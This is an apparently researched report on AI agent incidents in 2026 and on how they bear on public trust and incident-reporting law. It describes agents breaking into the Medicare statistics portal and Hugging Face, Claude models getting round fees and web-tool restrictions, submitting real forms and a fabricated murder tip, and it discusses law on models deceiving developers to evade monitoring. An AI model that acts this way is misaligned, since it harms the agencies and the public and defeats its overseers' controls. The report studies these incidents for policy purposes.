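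The tip was a fabrication about a real murder, even without an intention to deceive. If it had got through, detectives might have spent time on it, and it might have given a family false hope. The case is a weaker example of self-serving behaviour than the Medicare breach, because Claude gained nothing beyond completing an exercise it had set itself, and it could have completed a harmless one just as easily.

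### Working around restrictions

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It considers the impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July.

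In one evaluation, Mythos 5 obtained a local government's property data without paying the usual fee. The same model did something similar with a state agency's database while an Anthropic researcher was using it for work. The information was public and the sums were presumably small, but the model completed its task at the agencies' expense. Models also got around limits that Anthropic had placed on their web tools for security reasons.

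Other cases look more like mistakes. A research model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit the idea of persistence very well either, since no restriction was blocking Claude.

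The Medicare breach fits the pattern, because an agent that couldn't find a figure by permitted means used forbidden ones. Models from two developers behaved this way, which suggests that the cause is not specific to one company's training, though neither set of cases shows how often this happens.

Persistence is hard to remove because it also makes agents useful. Customers want an agent that tries another source when a page fails to load, but not one that treats a locked page as another fault to get around. A score based only on whether the agent found the answer can't distinguish between the two. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce the unwanted behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times, and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access protects outside websites but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

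Anthropic notified each affected agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't name most of the organisations publicly, both to protect vulnerable systems and because the organisations had asked it not to. This secrecy is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, but it leaves most residents with no way of knowing that their local or state government was involved. Philadelphians found out because their police department published a statement.

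### Robodebt

Ten years before the Medicare breach, Services Australia, then called the Department of Human Services, ran an automated debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which was a much more harmful failure.

The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. The software divided each person's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to explain the difference, and often demanded repayment if they couldn't produce payslips that might be years old.

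Suppose a benefit scheme pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, so she receives the full $500 in each. The software averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $50. It calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

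The software did this arithmetic as its designers intended. It was not AI, because it learned nothing from data. It was not neutral either, because the government was looking for overpayments and had counted on more than a billion dollars in savings. Because of the averaging, the government treated many people with irregular work as debtors and left them to prove it wrong.

In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under its Robodebt scheme, and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the families of young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

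Government lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in legislation. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. An appeal would have exposed the question to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal, and it continued the scheme for more than two years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

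Of the three government scandals, the Dutch one involved AI most clearly. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had made only minor mistakes, such as not paying a small part of the childcare costs themselves. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that they could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from earlier childcare benefit applications and selected new ones for checking. Its inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to look for problems in high-scoring applications without any explanation of the score. Parents trying to show that nothing was wrong were in an even worse position.

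The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also investigated entire groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The model helped officials choose whom to scrutinise, but people chose to treat small errors as fraud, and harsh rules determined what happened next. An unbiased model would have distributed the investigations more fairly, but parents with trivial errors would still have faced ruin.

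The authority had an interest in finding fraud because, according to Amnesty, it was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its anti-fraud work. A parliamentary inquiry described the treatment of parents as an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that searched for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. It could make someone appear to have worked while claiming benefits by spreading their earnings across a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread earnings across a year.

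MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone on staff reviewing the case. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

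The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement, and found that 93% were wrong. More than 40% of the findings that involved staff were also wrong, so adding a person helped but did not make the process reliable. In all, the agency falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. It stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

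MiDAS followed rules that people had written and, like Robodebt, was not AI in the sense of a system that learns. The penalties went into a fund the agency controlled, so the agency profited from false findings as well as true ones. This could happen without anybody wanting to punish innocent people. A system that treats a missing answer as proof of fraud will collect money from claimants who never saw the question, and an agency that measures fraud recovered will count that money as a success.

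### An intruder and an authority

The OpenAI agent could copy files from the Medicare portal, but it couldn't change any Australian's legal position. Robodebt could put a person in debt, and the government could then collect the money. This is the main reason crude software inside an agency has done more harm than a capable agent outside it. An intruder that reached individual claims or payment systems could do much more damage, so the comparison depends partly on what these agents happened to find.

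The two kinds of failure also come to light in different ways. Citizens had no way to notice the intrusion in June, and their government had missed it, so everybody depended on the developer to search its records and report what it found. With Robodebt, the people affected knew almost at once that something was wrong, because they received bills they didn't recognise, but they had no access to the method and no power to make the department stop.

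A government has a reason to speak openly about an outside intruder, since it can present itself as a victim. Albanese criticised OpenAI in public and took up the matter with Altman. A government has less reason to be open when its own system is at fault, because it may have to repay money and ministers may lose their jobs. The contrast isn't absolute, since the Medicare emails show that officials worried about publicity even when a foreign company was mainly to blame. But it suggests that citizens need a way to challenge a public system even if the agency doesn't admit a problem.

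The damage to trust should differ as well. The Medicare breach gives Australians reason to doubt Services Australia's ability to protect its systems, and to doubt OpenAI's integrity because it waited to report the breach. Robodebt gave them reason to doubt whether the agency meant them well. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the breach is mostly a problem of the agency's ability, while Robodebt is a problem of its benevolence and integrity. Better security can address doubts about the agency's ability, but it won't reassure a claimant who believes the agency is trying to take money from them.

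The two problems could combine if an agency gave a persistent agent authority over claims. Suppose the agent's task is to complete each file, and a required document is missing. Even without malice or hacking, the agent could complete the file by inventing an explanation, and the resulting decision would carry the force of law.

### The effect on trust in government

There is little direct evidence of how any of these cases changed trust in government. For the Medicare breach, the available polling predates the disclosure. The Straits Times reports that a JWS Research survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. The survey could serve as a baseline for attitudes to AI, but it does not measure trust in Medicare or Services Australia.

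National surveys are a poor guide to Robodebt's effect on public trust. Trust in Australia's federal government rose sharply in 2020, the year the government agreed to refund the debts, because the pandemic raised trust in many governments. The people Robodebt harmed were also a small part of the population, so a severe loss of trust among them could leave the national average almost unchanged.

In the Netherlands, trust in government fell after 2020. The scandal probably contributed, as did disputes over pandemic restrictions and a long struggle to form a new government. Two months after the cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats. Voters choose parties for many reasons, so this doesn't show that they had forgiven the tax authority. No survey appears to have tracked Michigan claimants' trust from before the false accusations to afterwards.

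In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people became less inclined to apply for benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure. Researchers could look for a similar effect in people's actual behaviour, using Australia's records of who received unlawful Robodebt bills and who later claimed benefits. They could compare people who were billed with others who had similar work histories but no bill, to see whether those billed were slower to claim when they next lost a job. A difference would show how many people went without money they were entitled to because they no longer wanted to deal with the agency.

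## Has public trust in AI fallen, and would a fall be harmful?

Americans feel worse about AI than they did in 2021, but most of that shift came well before the incidents of 2026. Their trust in the information AI produces has barely changed. Trust in AI companies is low in the United States, Britain and Australia. A further fall could do good or harm, depending on which systems people stopped relying on.

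### Trust in the technology

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest survey reached 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these percentages for people who were more concerned than excited:

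| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots came into wide use. The average has hardly changed since, but between 2024 and 2026 concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by nine points among those aged 50 to 64.

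Concern about AI differs from distrust of it, since someone may worry about unemployment and still believe what a chatbot tells them. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about both in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. But the share who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was already low and barely changed, at 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026.

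The wording of poll questions about AI greatly affects the results. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% thought AI does more harm than good, largely because respondents could also answer that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. The 39% is a sharp rise from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023.

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These are opinions about pace, and someone who completely trusts AI's answers could still think it is developing too fast.

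### Trust in the makers

People are more negative when pollsters ask about AI companies than when they ask about AI itself. In February 2026, 35% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI at least a fair amount. In September, only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but other surveys also find little confidence in the industry. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

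Gallup asks about businesses that use AI, which include operators as well as developers. The share of Americans who trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Morning Consult, which tracks consumers' opinions of brands, ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories. Laughlin (2026) reports in *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and declined in the following months.

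About three in five Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, as Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports. Tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

Only 4% of respondents to a survey by Australia's privacy regulator thought AI companies were trustworthy, Information Age reports. The regulator, which runs the survey every three years, published the result in late May 2026, four months before Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. But only 3% trusted social media companies, and people answering questions about privacy are already thinking about the misuse of data. The 4% probably reflects a general suspicion of technology companies as much as distrust of AI in particular.

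### Countries and sectors

The widest international survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The New Times (2025) reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that people had become less trusting and more worried in 17 countries also surveyed in 2022.

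Ipsos found a similar divide in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, but more call it negative (35%) than positive (10%), according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Part of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from the survey method, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss older, rural or less educated people.

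In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that no business sector had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. Scepticism was particularly high in finance, healthcare and travel. Only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Americans are less hostile to AI in medicine than in some other areas. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in healthcare and 43% expected more good than harm, while 64% expected more harm in education, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

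Gallup asked whether AI performs better or worse than people at particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Opinions of AI's ability therefore improved somewhat in three of the sectors where people have most to lose. However, patients still mostly doubt their health systems' use of AI, and most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Someone who thinks a bank's software gives competent advice may also still wonder whether that advice serves the customer or the bank.

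These surveys provide little evidence about trust in public offices' use of AI. Pew's 67% figure concerns the government as a regulator of AI, and someone who doubts its competence to regulate might still accept an AI decision on their benefits, or the other way round.

### Did misbehaviour cause the decline?

The disclosures of summer 2026 can't have started the fall in public trust. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. By then, Pew had finished its survey, Quinnipiac had recorded an 11-point rise in the share of people expecting harm from AI, and Morning Consult's data had shown trust in the AI industry falling for months.

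Earlier misbehaviour could still have contributed to the fall in trust. Trust in the industry peaked in the same month that Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection of X posts about misbehaving agents begins. But software professionals wrote many of those posts, and probably too few consumers read them to change national opinion. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached far more people, but many users liked it.

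Quinnipiac used the same wording before and after July to ask whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, compared with 53% in the poll published on September 30. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the margin for the difference between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. Polls of this size would have detected a jump like the one recorded in March, but not a small effect.

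This comparison has other limits. The question is about harm rather than trust, and the poll appeared only six days after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach and before Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip. The AP-NORC poll in October found 64% worried about the pace of AI. In February, Pew had found that nearly two-thirds said much the same. Different organisations asked those questions, but the results show no sign of a sudden change.

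There are signs that people in Britain are reacting to alarming news about AI, though not specifically to its misbehaviour. In an Opinium poll in September, almost a quarter of adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). People are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and they tend to agree with a cause that the question names. Records of their use would be better evidence.

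Several other causes could explain the decline at least as well:

- Jobs. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls. Pew found the same fear rising from 61% to 73% among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, just as this group became more concerned about AI generally. In September, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
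- Data centres. In a Politico poll, 37% of Americans supported a new data centre in their area, but only 12% did if it would add $50 to monthly energy prices. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that more people named electricity costs as their biggest concern (29%) than job losses (21%).
- Misinformation and privacy. When the Office for National Statistics (2026) asked British adults about AI's negative effects, 81% mentioned the difficulty of telling whether information is fake, and 77% the use of personal data without consent.
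- Large companies. King's College London found that 65% of the British public expect AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

The last two overlap with self-serving behaviour. People who object to a company taking their data without consent are objecting to a developer benefiting at their expense, even though no AI system misbehaved. The public also seems to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

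No study has isolated the effect of misbehaviour on public trust, but researchers may already have some of the data they need. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey that ran from July 5 to August 1. Respondents could not have known about OpenAI's role at Hugging Face before July 21, so researchers could compare trust in AI between people who answered before that date and those who answered later. They would need to adjust for any differences between people who answer surveys promptly and those who answer late.

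The Medicare breach offers a stronger test. Researchers could measure trust in OpenAI in Australia for a month before and a month after September 24, then subtract the change in a similar country less directly affected by the breach. Suppose trust fell from 25% to 18% in Australia and from 25% to 23% in the other country. The estimated effect would be 7 − 2 = 5 points. Morning Consult's monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people per brand and country. With 5,000 people in each of the four monthly samples, the margin of error would be about two points. With 700, it would be about six, too large to detect a five-point effect. Even a clear result would not separate the effect of the break-in by OpenAI's agent from the effect of the company taking months to report it. That would require an experiment in which some participants learned only of the break-in.

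### Why use grows without trust

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. If people used AI only when they trusted it, trust should have risen too.

One reason it didn't is that people often have little choice. To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, in which 70% of British respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Search engines and office software now include it by default. In the same survey, 42% were deliberately limiting their use, so people do act on their doubts where they can.

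People also choose uses where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to catch. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 20% had used it for medical advice. Asking a chatbot for recipes requires much less trust than letting an agent manage a pension, but a count of AI users doesn't distinguish between them.

People can also benefit from AI personally while worrying about its effect on society. A student who fears that AI will eliminate entry-level jobs gains nothing by refusing to use it, because the refusal won't affect whether the jobs survive and will give other applicants an advantage. This may be why young adults can be both keen users and increasingly worried.

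In YouGov's American data from October 2026, AI use was closely related to people's overall judgement of AI, but only weakly to whether they had any concerns about it. Among people with at least one concern, 55% used AI weekly, compared with 61% of those with none. Among weekly users, 52% thought AI's effect on society was positive and 22% negative, while among people who never used it the figures were 6% and 75% (Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026)). Having a concern distinguishes few people because 89% of Americans have at least one, whereas an overall judgement separates enthusiasts from opponents. The data don't show whether using AI makes people more positive or positive people are more likely to use it.

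### Would less trust do harm?

The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, considers low trust a serious problem. In its survey with Ipsos, 38% of British adults cited lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. If AI can improve medical care or public services, people who refuse to use it miss out on those benefits, and others may too if politicians respond to the distrust by blocking AI.

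Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm that lost public trust can do. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Another example is Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A and help prevent childhood blindness. Scientists announced it in 2000, but the Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Public opposition was one obstacle, and another was that early versions contained too little of the nutrient.

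Both examples show that distrust can cost lives when the feared technology is safer than what people use instead. Germany's reactors had decades of operating records, which researchers could compare with coal's. Many AI systems have no such record, and their harm may stay hidden, as when an AI adviser favours expensive funds. The comparison is stronger where independent evidence exists, such as crash rates for driverless taxis, than for general agents, whose developers were still discovering months-old break-ins in 2026. So far, distrust has also not stopped AI from spreading.

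Distrust is also reasonable for people who know how AI companies have reported incidents. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, and Cruise's reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Many people already rely on AI more than they should, despite expressing distrust in surveys, and more trust would make this worse. In the University of Melbourne's study, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI.

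However, indiscriminate distrust also does harm. If people think equally badly of every developer, a developer will not win customers by spending money on honest reporting or lose them by concealing its failures, so distrust would help bring about the conduct people suspect.

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that polls proved a crisis of trust, because people kept relying on institutions they claimed to distrust. In later work she argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, which is a better standard than simply trusting more. This means judging whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable at the particular task.

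Suppose a person uses five AI tools, three that serve them well and two that benefit their operators at the user's expense. The person is better off abandoning those two tools but worse off abandoning two of the others. Their trust in AI may fall by the same amount either way, and a pollster would record the same answer. Likewise, judging whether a national decline in trust is harmful requires evidence on whether people are abandoning the tools that work against their interests.

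O'Neill's standard is hard for individuals to meet. AP-NORC surveyed Americans in late July and early August, and only 20% thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026). Finding out whose interests a system serves is even harder.

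## What would the law require when AI misbehaves?

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. California and the European Union have reporting duties in force, and New York's starts on January 1, 2027. Their definitions of an incident mainly cover deaths, serious damage and loss of control, and leave out most of the behaviour that causes patients, customers and claimants to lose money or care. Australia has promised a broader duty but has not yet published a bill.

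| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Set by each member state |
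| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | "Critical safety incidents": mainly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
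| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models | The same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers reduced them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

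### The European rules

Article 73, the rule that most directly affects ordinary people, covers high-risk systems, including software used to decide on credit, job applications and public benefits. An operator that discovers a serious incident must inform the supplier. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so a benefits assistant's wrongful rejection of claims from one ethnic group could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. If an assistant closed unresolved cases to raise its score, that might not qualify unless claimants suffered serious harm or the closures broke a rule protecting their rights.

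The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 has little practical effect until they apply. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* also criticises the draft guidelines on Article 73 for giving users, academics and campaigners no structured way to report an incident. The Act separately lets anyone complain to a national authority about an infringement, but a claimant with only a rejection letter would have little evidence.

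Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires companies with powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI signed it in 2025.

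In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the dormant German wiki its agents had filled with posts. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the episode doesn't obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases because its signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether there was undue delay.

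It is less clear whether the AI Act covers the break-ins during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that have not reached the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a closed test onto the live internet could arguably be either exempt or covered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

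Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, found the documents they volunteered insufficient. On August 29, less than four weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Office began sending developers binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The power to request information may prove more useful than the duty to report, because officials can ask about an event without first establishing that it was a serious incident.

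### California's deception clause

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

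The fourth does not require any harm. Under *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, it applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exclusion for tests is sensible because developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them in order to find weaknesses, and without it they might have to report their own successful experiments. But it covers only tests meant to provoke the deception. It would apply if a model successfully hid its actions from a monitor because the developer had told it to, as a test of the monitor, but not if the model did the same during an ordinary arithmetic test. A developer could try to get around this limit by describing every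 test as a search for any kind of misbehaviour.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the clause to the Hugging Face break-in. They think the exclusion probably wouldn't have exempted OpenAI from reporting, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It is less certain that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than used every available means to solve the task. The hardest requirement to meet is increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under California's definition, which New York and Illinois share.

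The clause also covers only deception of the developer. If an airline's AI agent deceives a customer by inventing a refund, or a chatbot misleads a patient with flattery, that is not a critical safety incident, however often it happens. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering would not have qualified either.

California lets the public report suspected incidents, and New York will do the same. However, reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but with the companies' names removed, so patients or bank customers will learn almost nothing from it about whether to trust a particular system.

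### Washington's "not optional" statement

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule covers a model that deceives its users or escapes from a test if no personal data is exposed and investors are unaffected.

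Members of Congress have proposed further requirements. One bill would make companies report attempts by AI to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking precautions. Both were still proposals in mid-September 2026.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted a false murder tip and fictitious visa applications, the White House said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional". A Polish report, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, attributes the statement to the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The task force demanded immediate reports of every security breach and called such reporting a critical national security duty, but named no penalty for late reports.

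The statement has little legal force of its own, because the White House can't create a punishable duty for private companies by announcing one. It may still influence developers, because they want government contracts and fear stricter laws, and because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sits on the White House's AI task force.

The FTC has powers that the task force lacks. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertised strong safeguards while hiding known failures could face legal action, while one that made no such claims would be at less risk. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually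 has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed its investigation on September 30 but did not disclose whether it had found any violations.

### What Australia has promised

On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare breach, and his government accepted all of them. Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound safety reporting, including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting this recommendation doesn't make such reporting a legal requirement, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*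 (2026) notes.

The same day, however, four ministers made a firmer commitment. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, they promised that "strong mandatory safety and security protections will be legislated" for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. These companies would have to quickly report incidents to the government, manage serious risks, maintain security controls, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and follow updated standards.

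| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapid notification of incidents by frontier AI companies | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |
| A new AI safety regulator with power to seek significant penalties | Announced as a proposal; part of the same plans |
| Reporting that expressly covers misaligned behaviour | To be considered |
| Protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses | To be explored |
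| An offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | To be considered |
| The definition of an incident, the deadline and the size of penalties | Undecided |
| Reporting ransomware payments within 72 hours | Law since May 2025 |

The Australian duty could be much broader than the American ones because it names misaligned behaviour. An agent that invents financial data and hides this from its user is misaligned even if it doesn't break into any systems or endanger anyone's life. But the government hasn't defined "misaligned behaviour". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the meaning of "incident", "serious risk" and "rapidly" among the open questions.

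The duty would also fall on frontier AI companies, not on agencies or banks that use AI. It would not have applied to Robodebt, where the government was at fault and the software wasn't AI.

A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations of its own, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that these recommendations don't change the law either. The government has not released the full rapid review, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind the review's recommendations.

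### Would anyone have had to report the Medicare breach?

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, 2026, and the company first emailed Services Australia on September 10. The dates below show when a report would have been due, counting from August 12, if the breach had qualified. If OpenAI learned of the breach earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier.

| Regime | Was a report due? | Date if the breach qualified |
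|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | No: the agent was not a high-risk system, and the rules had not taken effect | None |
| EU Article 55 and the code | Doubtful | August 17 |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | August 27 |
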